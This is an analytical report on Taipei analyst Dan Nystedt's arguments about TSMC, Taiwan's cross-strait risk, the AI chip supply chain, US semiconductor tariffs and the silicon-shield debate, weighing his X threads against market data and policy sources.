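# Dan Nystedt on Taiwan cross-strait risk and the AI chip supply chain

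## Who Dan Nystedt is and why Taiwan matters to AI chips

Dan Nystedt is a financial analyst in Taipei who posts on X, in English, about Taiwan and the semiconductor industry. AI runs on specialised processors, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the best ones, mainly in Taiwan, which China claims as its own. The supply of AI compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, therefore depends heavily on what happens to Taiwan. Nystedt has followed the disputes this dependence has caused, including those over the charge that Taiwan stole the US chip industry and over TSMC's expansion in Arizona.

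### Nystedt's background and his posts

insideHPC's *Taiwan-Based Analyst Dan Nystedt Talks East-West Tech Tensions*, the introduction to a podcast interview, gives the outline of his career. He is vice president of research at TriOrient Investments, a private institutional investor that has been active in Asian markets since 2010. Before that he was a journalist, and he is fluent in Chinese. The archive of the trade publication IT World Canada has stories from the mid-2000s under the byline Nystedt, almost certainly the same man, on Intel's decision to drop its "Intel Inside" slogan and on Samsung's guilty plea in a US price-fixing case.

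Nystedt argues like an investor, and tends to start with which companies will have orders, cash and working factories next year. In early 2025 the press was full of rumours that TSMC would take over the foundry business of the American chipmaker Intel. Intel mostly makes its own chips, but was trying to become a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. In an interview for Domino Theory's *Trump Is Trying to Force a Revival of Chip Manufacturing*, Nystedt said that Intel needed capital and time more than it needed TSMC's technology. Intel was burning through cash, he said, and a company that runs out is "a dead business, even if you're profitable". He also doubted that a takeover would help the United States, which wanted several manufacturers to choose from but would get one larger TSMC. He thought it more sensible for TSMC to put some money into Intel's foundry business,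 possibly alongside chip designers such as Nvidia.

This reasoning is useful for understanding companies, but less so for judging whether Beijing will order a blockade. Balance sheets are little help with that question, and Nystedt has no special authority on it. TriOrient may also own shares in companies he writes about, which would be a conflict of interest.

Many of his posts are short English accounts of what a Taiwanese news outlet has reported or an executive has said. In late 2025 he passed on a Central News Agency report about the "N-2" principle, under which TSMC may take abroad only manufacturing technology at least two generations behind its newest. Lin Fa-cheng, vice chairman of the National Science Council, had described the principle at a hearing in Taiwan's legislature. PC Gamer's *Taiwan plans to keep cutting-edge nodes close to home* credited the story to the agency "via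 Dan Nystedt on X". The article said that once TSMC makes 1.4nm chips in Taiwan, its American factories will be able to make 1.6nm ones. That example does not fit the rule, because 1.6nm comes immediately before 1.4nm in TSMC's sequence, and a reader of PC Gamer cannot tell who introduced it. The evidence in such a case is Lin's statement to the legislature. Choosing the item and putting it into English does not commit Nystedt to a view on whether the rule is wise or will last.

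In other posts, some of them long threads, he argues a case of his own, as in his answer to the charge that Taiwan stole the chip industry. In a shorter post from February 2025, when the Intel rumours reached the Taiwanese press, he listed three headlines under the words "'Media reports' gone wild". One announced that Taiwan was finished. He attributed them to "pro-Chinese Communist Party/anti-America media". Tom's Hardware's *TSMC and Intel rumors stoke Taiwanese fears of losing its 'Silicon Shield'* reproduced the list. The headlines are alarmist, but they do not by themselves establish the outlets' political loyalties, and Tom's Hardware noted that the Taiwanese coverage also quoted analysts who considered TSMC's move abroad inevitable. Nystedt may well be right about who was stirring the fear, but plenty of people with no sympathy for Beijing felt it too. A few weeks later, Domino Theory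 described anxiety among the Taiwanese public in general.

### From design to server

Making an AI chip takes several kinds of company. Designers such as Nvidia and AMD design the circuits and sell the finished product, but they own no factories. They send the design to a foundry, which manufactures it in a factory called a fab. The fab makes chips on silicon wafers by laying down and etching away material in hundreds of precise steps. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres, such as 5nm, 3nm and 2nm. These labels no longer match any dimension on the chip, but a smaller number still means a newer process, which fits more transistors into the same area and uses less power for each calculation. A leading-edge chip is made with the newest process.

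The wafer then goes for packaging. For a simple chip, this mostly means cutting it from the wafer, enclosing it and adding electrical contacts. AI processors need advanced packaging, which places the processor close to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and connects them so that data arrives fast enough to keep the processor busy. Server assemblers then mount the packaged chips on boards and build these into machines for data centres, with power supplies, cooling and network connections. A shortage at any stage delays the later ones, so a finished wafer adds no AI computing capacity while it waits for packaging.

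Chip companies once did most of this work themselves. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, dates the shift to specialisation to TSMC's founding in 1987. It also notes that American companies still earn more than half of the world's chip revenue. Much of that money goes to design, while Taiwan's strength is manufacturing.

In a February 2026 lecture, Chris Miller, who wrote the 2022 book *Chip War*, said that not a single country could make even "a moderately advanced chip on its own" (Regan, 2026, *Chips and Chokepoints*). The United States has the largest overall share of the industry but relies on Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China for critical links. Miller's list of specialised segments included design software, pure silicon wafers and the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. South Korea leads in HBM. Taiwan is important but not self-sufficient.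 Nvidia's business would stop without Taiwan's fabs, and those fabs would stop without foreign machines and materials.

Packaging and assembly are harder to measure than manufacturing. Evertiq's *Localisation of chip manufacturing rising*, citing the Taipei market research firm TrendForce, gives Taiwan 20 percent of world packaging and testing in 2021, the largest share of any country, and 27 percent of chip design, the second largest. Those numbers predate the AI boom and combine the packaging of cheap chips with advanced packaging. They probably understate Taiwan's weight in AI, because TSMC does much of the advanced packaging for AI processors itself, and some wafers from its Arizona fab are shipped across the Pacific for that step. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Wistron are among the leaders in assembly, but they run factories in several countries, so the servers they make are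 not necessarily built in Taiwan.

### What the market shares measure

TSMC took 72.5 percent of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, on sales of nearly $40.2 billion, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung of South Korea was second with 5.9 percent, followed by China's SMIC with 5.4 percent and UMC, another Taiwanese company, with 3.9 percent. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reported that this was TSMC's largest share ever. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* gives a similar estimate of 73 percent for the first quarter of 2026, up from 69 percent at the end of 2024. AI is a large part of the reason for TSMC's lead. According to TrendForce, demand for AI server processors kept TSMC's 5/4nm and 3nm lines fully booked, and 2nm chips brought in revenue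 for the first time.

Taiwan's share is somewhat higher than TSMC's, because UMC and two smaller Taiwanese foundries in TrendForce's top ten, VIS and PSMC, bring the total to about 78 percent. That agrees with the "over 78%" in the description of *Taiwan at the Core* (2026) on a Taiwanese government website. However, TrendForce ranks foundries by company, not fab location, so TSMC's 72.5 percent includes wafers made in Arizona and Japan, where a blockade of Taiwan would not stop its fabs.

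Taiwan has a smaller share of the world's foundry capacity than of its foundry revenue. TrendForce estimated in *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence* (2023) that Taiwan had about 46 percent of capacity that year, ahead of China with 26 percent, South Korea with 12 percent and the United States with 6 percent. It expected Taiwan's share to fall to 41 percent by 2027. Most of the difference between the capacity and revenue shares comes from price, because a foundry charges far more for a leading-edge wafer than for a wafer of simple chips for cars or kitchen appliances. Revenue is the better guide to AI compute because it gives more weight to the expensive processes used for AI processors, but neither figure covers AI chips alone.

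TSMC's customers have few alternatives. In 2023 the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* counted only three companies with fabs able to make sub-10nm logic chips (chips that process data rather than store it) at commercial scale: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. UMC and GlobalFoundries had chosen not to compete at that level. Samsung's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about a twelfth of TSMC's, so it could hardly have absorbed TSMC's orders at short notice. This gives TSMC bargaining power over its customers. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) describes an October earnings call at which the company reported record profits and, in the view of supply-chain sources, asserted that power more openly than before.

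TSMC also has practical reasons to start each new process in Taiwan. Wong Chan-Yuan, a professor at National Tsing Hua University, told Domino Theory that mass production takes much trial and adjustment before enough of the chips on each wafer work, and that it is cheapest to do this in Taiwan and copy the result elsewhere. Nystedt pointed to the process engineers, who have to learn how to put a new chip into production. High-speed rail takes them across Taiwan in a few hours, while flying them to Arizona would cause delays that customers do not want. He thought quicker transfers might be possible "down the road". TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, was more categorical in June 2026, when South Korea and Arizona were both trying to build rival clusters of suppliers. *TSMC chairman dismisses rival cluster pushes, says Taiwan's supply chain remains unmatched* (Chen, 2026) reports his remarks. Wei has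 an interest in saying this, particularly to an audience in Taiwan.

### The "90 percent" figure

Politicians and journalists often say that Taiwan, or TSMC, makes 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. The number usually comes from a summary that the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body of US chipmakers, drew from its work with Boston Consulting Group. It put 92 percent of the world's manufacturing capacity below 10nm in Taiwan and the other 8 percent in South Korea (SIA 2021). The association's *State of the Industry Report* from the same year dates the overseas concentration to 2019 and ties it to logic chips (SIA 2021), details that later users omit. The 92 percent is therefore Taiwan's share of the world's capacity to make logic chips below 10nm around 2019, counting every company on the island. It measures what fabs could produce, not what they sold.

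People who repeat it tend to change at least one of these terms. For instance, Contrary Research's *Building an American TSMC* says, in the present tense, that TSMC itself manufactures "close to 92%" of the most advanced chips.

The number is also out of date. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead* gives a later split, for 2022, of 69 percent for Taiwan and 31 percent for South Korea in logic chips made on processes below 10nm. The same article reports a forecast from Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute that the United States will have 28 percent of leading-edge manufacturing by 2032. "Below 10nm" also no longer means "most advanced", because it includes 7nm, which is several generations behind the 2nm chips that TSMC now sells. Taiwan's share of 3nm and 2nm production might well be 90 percent or more today, but that is a different statistic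 and would need its own evidence. It is safer to say that TSMC makes most of the leading AI processors and that most of its leading-edge capacity is still in Taiwan.

### Cross-strait risk and the silicon shield

Taiwan lies about 110 miles off the Chinese coast. The People's Republic of China has never governed it, but regards it as part of China and has not ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan has its own elected government, army and currency, but few countries recognise it as a state. The United States moved its recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1979. That year Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which provides for the sale of defensive weapons to Taiwan but does not commit the United States to fight for it. Washington has since avoided saying whether it would, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. The policy is meant to discourage China from attacking and Taiwan from declaring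 independence, because neither can be sure what the United States would do. President Joe Biden said several times that US forces would defend Taiwan, and each time officials added that the policy had not changed.

Cross-strait risk is the risk that China attacks, blockades or otherwise coerces Taiwan. For chip supply, coercion short of invasion matters almost as much as an invasion. A blockade could halt production without damaging any fabs, because they need imported fuel, chemicals and spare parts, and it could also stop finished chips from reaching customers. Concentrating production in Taiwan brings other dangers too, and Miller gave the example of a devastating earthquake. Nystedt objected to a TSMC takeover of Intel's fabs because of another risk, dependence on a single company, which would remain even if TSMC moved half its production to Arizona.

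The silicon shield is the idea that chips protect Taiwan from attack. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the phrase in 2001. It combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other: that China will hold back because a war would cut off chips its own economy needs, and that the United States and its allies have a reason to defend Taiwan because they need the same chips. *Star Hostage* (Brazil and Brazil, 2026) accepts both, arguing that if TSMC lost its dominance, the deterrent effect would shrink greatly and Washington's support might weaken too. This argument assumes that the shield works now, which other analysts dispute. It also explains why a new fab in Arizona, which American officials regard as insurance, can look to people in Taiwan like one less reason for anyone to defend them.

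## The claim that Taiwan stole the chip industry, and the tariff threat

Donald Trump said during his 2024 presidential campaign that Taiwan had taken America's chip business. He repeated the charge in office on 7 March 2025, saying that Taiwan "stole it from us", then added that he did not blame the Taiwanese and gave them credit, according to the US-Taiwan Business Council's *Special Commentary*. If Taiwan took the factories, a tariff that forces them back can look fair. Nystedt disputed the history in a thread on 30 October 2024 and the tariff in another on 2 February 2025.

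### The thread of 30 October 2024

The October thread runs to 17 posts and begins with the chip industry of the 1980s. At the time, a company that wanted to design chips without owning a fab had to rent spare capacity from a larger chipmaker, which often sold competing products and had little to rent out when business was good.

Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987 purely as a foundry. *Semiconductor Tariffs as Policy Whiplash* (Peng, 2025), a law article from National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, argues like Nystedt that this worked because TSMC does not design chips and so does not compete with its customers. A new design company could spend its money on engineers while TSMC paid for the fab. In Nystedt's account, American designers grew very large once the cost of a fab no longer held them back, and Japan, the main rival of the US industry in the 1980s, fell behind.

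He supports this by noting that five US chip designers were together worth more than $4.8 trillion and that US companies took 50.2 percent of the world's chip revenue in 2023. He argues that such designers "would not exist" without TSMC. He also concedes that the United States lost manufacturing, partly through its own choices.

### How well the history holds up

The charge of theft is wrong. Taiwan's chip industry began in the 1970s with technology licensed from the American company RCA, and TSMC's customers chose to send it their orders.

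The complaint about state support is more serious. *美301調查出爐！對台稅率最高15% 貿易代表署列台灣｢不合理行為及政策｣* (張, 2026) summarises findings against Taiwan that the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) published in November 2026. USTR objected to repeated government plans for high-tech manufacturing, state-led research, industrial clusters and special financing, and blamed them for lost American output, exports, jobs and investment. TSMC fits part of that description, since Taiwan's government was its largest founding investor. But the United States now gives chipmakers similar support, and awarded TSMC itself $6.6 billion under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American fabs.

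Nystedt's "would not exist" is too strong if taken literally. AMD (founded in 1969) and Qualcomm (1985) are both older than TSMC, and AMD ran its own fabs until 2009. It is plausible that they would not have survived, or would be much smaller, without a foundry to make their chips, but someone other than TSMC might have built a good one. Nvidia, founded in 1993, fits his argument better because it has never owned a fab. It was also worth about $3.4 trillion when he wrote, so most of his $4.8 trillion figure reflects what investors expected Nvidia to earn from AI.

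The American chip industry's recovery from Japanese competition had more causes than the division of labour between designers and foundries, which Nystedt credits for it. Peng describes the 1986 agreement, negotiated under the threat of American anti-dumping duties, that required Japan to monitor the export prices of its chips and open its market to foreign ones. South Korean memory makers also took business from the Japanese. Trade pressure was thus part of the American recovery, which complicates Nystedt's case against tariffs. The precedent has limits, though, because Japanese chipmakers in the 1980s sold heavily to customers in the United States, while many of today's chips go from Taiwan to assembly plants in other countries and never enter the US as chips.

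The revenue figure has a different weakness. It counts companies by headquarters, and it includes Intel and Micron, which make most of their own chips and owe much less to TSMC. *Trump's Proposed Tariffs on Taiwanese Semiconductors Would Backfire*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, puts the US share of world chip production at 10 or 12 percent in 2020, after a fall of 70 percent in thirty years. American companies therefore earn about half of chip revenue, though only roughly a tenth of manufacturing takes place in the United States. Nystedt is right that this arrangement made the United States richer, but it also means that a blockade of Taiwan could stop a large amount of American business. Both the benefit and the exposure grow as Nvidia becomes more valuable.

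### The thread of 2 February 2025

On 27 January 2025 Trump proposed tariffs of up to 100 percent on chips made in Taiwan. Nystedt replied six days later with a 25-post thread. In the opening posts he calls tariffs the wrong tool and says they would hurt Apple, American AI companies and American makers of chipmaking equipment.

A tariff would hurt Apple and the AI companies because the importer pays it, and the importer is usually TSMC's customer or someone further down the supply chain. ITIF cites research on the US-China trade war which found that American consumers bore most of the cost through higher prices. Equipment makers would also suffer if higher chip prices reduced orders, because TSMC would have less reason to buy machines. Many of TSMC's suppliers of machines and materials are American.

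The cost of a chip tariff depends on what customs counts as a chip. *How a TSMC Tax Would be a FAFO Move for the US*, an article in the Taipei newsletter Culpium, analyzed US trade data for 2024. Imports of stand-alone chips from Taiwan came to only $10 billion. Modules and similar goods, including the circuit boards on which Nvidia sells its AI processors, added $22.6 billion, and partly or fully assembled computers another $23.6 billion. A tariff on stand-alone chips would therefore miss most of the AI trade and fall instead on products such as AMD's server processors, some of which would rise from more than $10,000 each to more than $20,000 under a 100 percent rate.

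### A tariff on an AI data centre

Suppose a data centre has $1 billion to spend on 10,000 AI servers at $100,000 each. Culpium gives that as a minimum price for Nvidia's A100 systems, which are now several generations old. Modern servers cost more, but the example is meant to show proportions.

If the servers arrive from Taiwan fully assembled, a tariff on stand-alone chips adds nothing to their cost. A tariff that includes servers adds $250 million at 25 percent and $1 billion at 100 percent. An operator that cannot raise its budget could buy only 8,000 servers at the 25 percent rate, losing a fifth of its planned computing power, or 5,000 at the 100 percent rate, losing half.

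The operator could instead have the servers assembled in Texas. If imported modules and parts make up $800 million of the $1 billion, a 25 percent tariff on them costs $200 million, $50 million less than the tariff on finished servers. Assembly in Texas then saves money only if it adds less than $50 million in other costs. If the tariff applies to parts but not to finished servers, assembly in Texas becomes the more expensive option. Culpium warned that high component tariffs could send work to Mexico or Vietnam in this way. All of these options still depend on TSMC, because no American fab could supply the processors in similar volume.

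Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, counted $143.2 billion of computer processing units entering the United States in the first half of 2026. A 25 percent tariff on all of them would have come to $35.8 billion if imports had not fallen in response.

Rhodium Group's *Trump Has A Bold Vision for Artificial Intelligence. Tariffs Could Wreck It* describes the resulting policy conflict. The administration wanted foreign companies to promise to build fabs and data centres in America, but it planned to tax the chips and machines that go into them. Rhodium, a research firm, argued that companies keep such promises only if the projects make economic sense, and that high tariffs on the inputs would make them uneconomic.

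TIME quoted an industry specialist who thought many companies could absorb the cost of a tariff because demand for AI was so strong and margins were so comfortable. That may be true of Nvidia and the largest cloud companies, but it is less convincing for a smaller operator that relies on borrowed money. Even a company that can afford a tariff has less left to spend on servers.

### The case for tariffs

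Supporters of tariffs make two main arguments, and Nystedt's list of victims does not directly address either. One is that a country that buys many chips has leverage, because it can threaten to tax them and then offer relief to companies that build fabs on its soil. Hutcheson, a veteran industry analyst, called Trump's combination of tariffs and TSMC a "master stroke" that replaced "wishful thinking" in *The Chip Insider®–Trump’s Semiconductor Strategy*. His view shows that expert opinion was not unanimous.

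The other argument is that a subsidy helps build a fab but does not bring it orders, while a tariff on imports gives customers a reason to use it. A commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation recommended combining the two, as China does. Culpium opposes a tax on Taiwanese chips but accepts that tariffs have worked elsewhere. India used them to attract electronics assembly, but it already had the workers and factories. It could also choose among several companies, while the United States had only TSMC for leading-edge chips.

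ITIF's main objection is that tariffs are a minor consideration in deciding where to put a fab. A modern fab can cost more than $30 billion, companies weigh up to 500 factors, and building and running one in the United States costs about 30 percent more over ten years than in Asia. But ITIF overlooks that the 30 percent applies to costs, while a tariff applies to the import price, which includes the profit. If a chip costs $50 to make in Taiwan and sells for $100, making it in America adds $15 and a 25 percent tariff adds $25, so on paper the tariff makes the American fab cheaper.

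A tariff helps an American fab win orders only if the fab exists and has spare capacity, and its owner will build it only if they expect the tariff to last as long as the fab. A company deciding in 2025 whether to build a plant that would open several years later had little reason to expect that, because the policy changed within weeks. ITIF also warned that Taiwanese companies might move to India, Japan or Malaysia if those countries faced lower tariffs. A tariff on chips from every country would prevent this but raise the cost of all chip imports. Even then, according to Miller (2025), American chips would not necessarily replace the imports, because the United States has hardly any of the labour-intensive packaging and assembly that moved to Asia from the 1960s on.

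In a May 2025 letter to the Commerce Department, TSMC argued that tariffs could reduce demand for its customers' products, and that lower revenue could undermine its "financial capacity to timely execute its ambitious Arizona project". It asked the government to exempt companies that had already committed to building in the United States. fansink, a member of the SemiWiki forum, reposted a PCMag article that quotes the letter. The financial warning is hard to take at face value because TSMC has since reported record profits. The point about demand is sounder, because the Arizona fabs serve the same American customers who would pay the tariff.

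Other letters in the same article show how much American companies' interests differed. Hewlett Packard Enterprise said it had no alternative to importing chips for the servers it builds in the United States. Intel, which has American fabs to fill and was the likeliest beneficiary of a tariff, wanted protection for wafers made in the United States but exemptions for the foreign equipment it uses. It said that moving its entire supply chain to the United States was not economically feasible.

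### What the United States did

Trump announced his "reciprocal" tariffs on 2 April 2025. The rate for Taiwan was 32 percent, but chips were exempt, as PC Gamer noted. On 13 April Trump said that this was no exception and that chips were only moving to "a different tariff bucket". The Commerce Department opened an investigation under Section 232, the law that lets a president impose tariffs on imports judged to threaten national security. In August Trump again promised a rate of 100 percent, now exempting companies that were building in the United States or had committed to it, as Fortune (2025) reported. That exemption was close to what TSMC had asked for.

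The tariff that took effect in January 2026 was far smaller. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) describes a 25 percent rate on a narrow class of advanced processors, defined by their performance and memory bandwidth, with seven exceptions for particular uses. One exception covers chips for American data centres, the main buyers of the AI processors the tariff targeted, so the imports Hsiao counted entered the country almost untaxed.

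The same month, the US Department of Commerce announced a trade deal with Taiwan under which Taiwanese companies would make at least $250 billion of new direct investments in American chip, energy and AI production. Taiwan's general tariff rate would be 15 percent. According to the Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that he expected Taiwan to announce a further $20 billion to $30 billion.

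Lutnick had also proposed, in September 2025, that the United States make half of the chips it needs and Taiwan the other half. In January 2026 he spoke of bringing 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America. Taiwan's government rejected both. The second demand was much larger, because the United States needs only part of what Taiwan makes. TSMC said in its letter that Arizona would eventually have about 30 percent of the company's capacity for 2nm and newer processes. By the company's estimate, that would roughly cover American demand for such chips, but it would still fall short of 40 percent of even TSMC's newest capacity.

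The trade deal did not settle the chip tariff. In June 2026 Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said that before any wider tariff, Taiwan wanted agreement on a duty-free quota for companies investing in the United States and a list of exempt products. Until then, she said, the later the tariff came, the better, according to 中央社's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026). A Commerce Department report that would inform the decision on the future of the data-centre exemption was due on 1 July, but Stan found it still unpublished in late August.

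That month officials were considering wider duties that would cover consumer electronics and servers, according to *US considers sweeping new tariffs on foreign semiconductors* (Ramesh, 2026). Stan cites an estimate from the Computer and Communications Industry Association that ending the exemption would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. The association's members include some of the largest data-centre operators, so its estimate is probably at the high end. Lutnick has said that a broad chip tariff is coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

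Meanwhile, the reciprocal tariffs on Taiwan's other exports lost their legal basis, and a temporary worldwide 10 percent tariff replaced them until 24 July 2026. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026) reported that a 10 percent rate on certain Taiwanese goods then took effect under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. That rate was still in force at the start of December.

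USTR's November findings would raise the 10 percent tariff to as much as 15 percent, the level in the trade deal. Chips are again excluded, according to *美301新關稅點名台灣 稅率上限15%* (陳, 2026). The increase cannot take effect before a public hearing on 25 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production, retains 15% cap* (2026). A separate 15 percent tariff on polysilicon, the raw material for wafers, was set for 4 December 2026. *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff* (Chuang, 2026) mentions exemptions for chip companies with American investments, which again offer tariff relief in exchange for building in the United States.

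### Whether TSMC's pledge counts against Nystedt

A month after Nystedt called tariffs the wrong tool, TSMC added $100 billion to the $65 billion it had already committed to Arizona. That April, Fortune (2025) reported that Trump said his tariff threat was the reason. Lutnick said at the White House announcement that TSMC was investing more to "avoid the tariffs".

Peng doubts that tariffs were decisive. She gives weight to customers such as Apple, which wanted some of their chips made outside Taiwan, and to TSMC's need for good relations with a government that might otherwise open an antitrust case. She also cites TSMC's first American fab, planned in 1996 without subsidies or political pressure. Costs there were about 50 percent higher than in Taiwan, and Chang later called the venture "a wasteful and ultimately futile exercise". Peng infers that TSMC would not expand in Arizona without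 strong support from customers. The same history could also support the opposite conclusion, since it gave TSMC good reason to stay at home until somebody pushed it. Customers had already worried about Taiwan for years before the sudden change in Washington in early 2025.

The threat therefore probably affected the size and timing of the pledge, though nobody outside TSMC can say by how much. This counts against any claim that tariffs give the United States no leverage over TSMC. It does much less to weaken Nystedt's argument that a 100 percent tariff would be harmful, because a threat can work precisely when carrying it out would be very harmful. Each time the administration moved from threats to an actual tariff, it exempted the AI companies he had said would be hurt, which supports his argument. But the 100 percent rate has never applied, so his forecast of the damage remains untested.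 TSMC also still has to turn its pledge into working fabs.

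## TSMC's Arizona expansion and the silicon shield

Trump accused Taiwan of taking America's chip industry, but a common worry in Taiwan is that Washington is taking TSMC. Nystedt called that idea a Chinese Communist Party talking point in a thread on 4 December 2022, more than two years before the tariff threat.

### The thread of 4 December 2022

Nystedt pointed to the rankings of Taiwanese chip companies and to TSMC's practice of building its newest fabs in Taiwan first. He also estimated that TSMC would spend more than $200 billion on fabs and equipment from 2020 to 2030, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC had then committed $12 billion to Arizona. Two days later it raised that to $40 billion, still only a fifth of his estimate.

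The rankings help his case a little, because Taiwan would have a large chip industry even with less of TSMC. But UMC does not make leading-edge chips, which are the ones people fear losing.

His spending estimate proved low. TSMC's capital spending came to about $144 billion from 2020 to 2024, and the company expected to spend another $40 billion to $42 billion in 2025, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. It budgeted $60 billion to $64 billion for 2026 and left that budget unchanged in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Together, these figures total $244 billion to $250 billion over seven years, with four years of his period left. Nystedt did say "over", and he wrote four days after ChatGPT's release, when hardly anyone expected AI to need so many chips.

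The claim that most of the money went to Taiwan is harder to check because TSMC divides its 2026 budget by technology, not by country. Advanced processes get 70 to 80 percent, specialty ones get about 10 percent, and the rest goes to packaging, testing and related work. The number of planned plants gives a rough idea of the split. 张 reports in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account of the October 2026 earnings call, that TSMC plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. Taiwan would therefore have about 70 percent of the plants, but its share of the money is probably smaller because building in the United States costs more.

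The Arizona pledge has grown far beyond anything Nystedt was discussing. It reached $165 billion in March 2025, and C.C. Wei added another $100 billion on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), for advanced packaging and several more fabs making 2nm and newer chips. The new total of $265 billion is more than TSMC will have spent worldwide from 2020 to 2026. Analysts asked twice for a timetable, and Wei said that there was a plan but no firm schedule, and that the pace would depend on the market and customers.

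Nystedt's forecast of "mostly in Taiwan" was safe in 2022 and is probably still right despite this pledge, but by a smaller margin. If TSMC spends $75 billion a year from 2027 to 2030, the average forecast for 2027 that 张 cites from a Bloomberg survey, its total spending since 2020 would reach about $547 billion. If the entire $265 billion pledge went into Arizona by 2030, Arizona would have 48 percent of that total, and TSMC's fabs in Japan and Germany could push the foreign share past half. This is an extreme case, because some of the pledge will almost certainly be spent later.

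His point about the newest fabs has held up better. TSMC began volume production of 3nm chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022. Its second Arizona fab, also for 3nm, is due to start in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than first planned. In an interview for UncoverAlpha's *TSMC*, a 2025 write-up by an investor, Nystedt explained part of Arizona's lag behind Taiwan. He said that in Taiwan the company knows the regulations and the firms that build its fabs, and the government helps it move quickly, while in the United States the speed depends on how much red tape the government removes.

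The evidence on rankings, fabs and budgets bears on whether Washington is taking TSMC, but it doesn't show that the story came from Beijing. To trace the story, Nystedt would need evidence such as early examples from Chinese state media that Taiwanese outlets then copied. Chinese propagandists may have spread a worry that began in Taiwan. By 2025, Taiwanese people could find grounds for that worry in Lutnick's proposal that America make half of its own chips. Asia Times linked Taiwan's refusal to public faith in the silicon shield. People could share that faith and resent the proposal without having heard any Chinese propaganda.

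### The thread of 5 March 2025

In a thread on 5 March 2025, two days after the White House announced the $165 billion pledge, Nystedt relayed fears about property prices, lost technology and the silicon shield, along with officials' replies. He did not give his own verdict, so the thread is poor evidence that he had come to share the fears. However, he now treated something close to the story he had blamed on Beijing in 2022 as ordinary public concern.

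The new $100 billion was to pay for three more fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research and development centre. Reactions in Taiwan differed, according to a Taipei Times explainer from the same week. Ko Ju-chun, a lawmaker from the opposition Nationalist Party, said the more TSMC makes in the United States, the less reason Washington will have to help Taiwan. Richard Hu of the Taiwan Center for Security Studies thought Trump wanted to make TSMC in effect part of the American chip industry. Su Tzu-yun of the Institute for National Defense and Security Research expected the investment to make Taiwan safer by building trust with Washington.

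President Lai Ching-te's office promised to review the deal and to keep the most advanced processes in Taiwan. This promise addresses the fear of losing technology better than it addresses Ko's concern. If the United States could make enough slightly older chips to supply its data centres, it would depend less on Taiwan even if the newest process stayed there.

### Whether chips deter Beijing

Ko's argument depends on the shield existing. Addison's 2001 book is subtitled *Taiwan's Protection Against Chinese Attack*, and that protection is supposed to come from the economic cost of a war. The Casimir Pulaski Foundation, a Polish think tank, cites a Bloomberg estimate that a large war over Taiwan would cost the world economy about $10 trillion, nearly a tenth of its annual output. China would bear a good part of that.

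One weakness of the silicon shield idea is that fabs valuable enough to protect Taiwan may also be worth seizing. McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, thinks this fear is overblown. McCallion is a fellow at Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy. Fighting could damage the fabs, and many of the engineers might leave or refuse to cooperate. Even undamaged fabs need machines and materials from the United States and its allies, especially the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Without new equipment and spare parts, captured fabs would soon fall behind.

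McCallion is just as doubtful that chips prevent an attack. He argues that if economic losses can deter China, it will wait until it can make its own chips and then attack. If it is willing to fight the United States over Taiwan, it has already accepted losses much larger than those from a chip shortage. He cites a RAND study's estimate that a year of severe war would reduce China's economic output by 25 to 35 percent and that of the United States by 5 to 10 percent.

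This argument is neat but overlooks a leader who is undecided about going to war. Such a leader would consider all the likely losses together, and losing Taiwan's chips could matter if the decision is close. If China waits until it can make its own chips, it has also been deterred for that long. China has tried for years to become self-sufficient, and McCallion himself describes how far it fell short of its targets. He wants Washington to gain time, and the shield may provide some of it.

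In *A strategy for staying out*, a March 2026 paper for the Brookings Institution, Kavanagh argues that the United States should announce that it will not fight for Taiwan. But she accepts that Beijing depends on TSMC for now and is probably deterred by the prospect of losing it. She also thinks the United States would recover from the loss sooner than China would, because it has the design software and intellectual property that China lacks. Eyck Freymann, a Hoover Institution fellow interviewed by Chandran (2026) in *Taiwan's chips power the global economy. China holds the leverage*, also considers the shield real but overrated.

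Pham and Scholten (2026) suggest in *The Chain of Peace* that ASML might do more to prevent a war than aircraft carriers or nuclear weapons, because TSMC's most advanced fabs cannot operate without its machines. That dependence would discourage China from attacking to take over the fabs, but it would do much less to deter an attack meant only to stop them supplying the United States.

### Whether AI makes Taiwan a target

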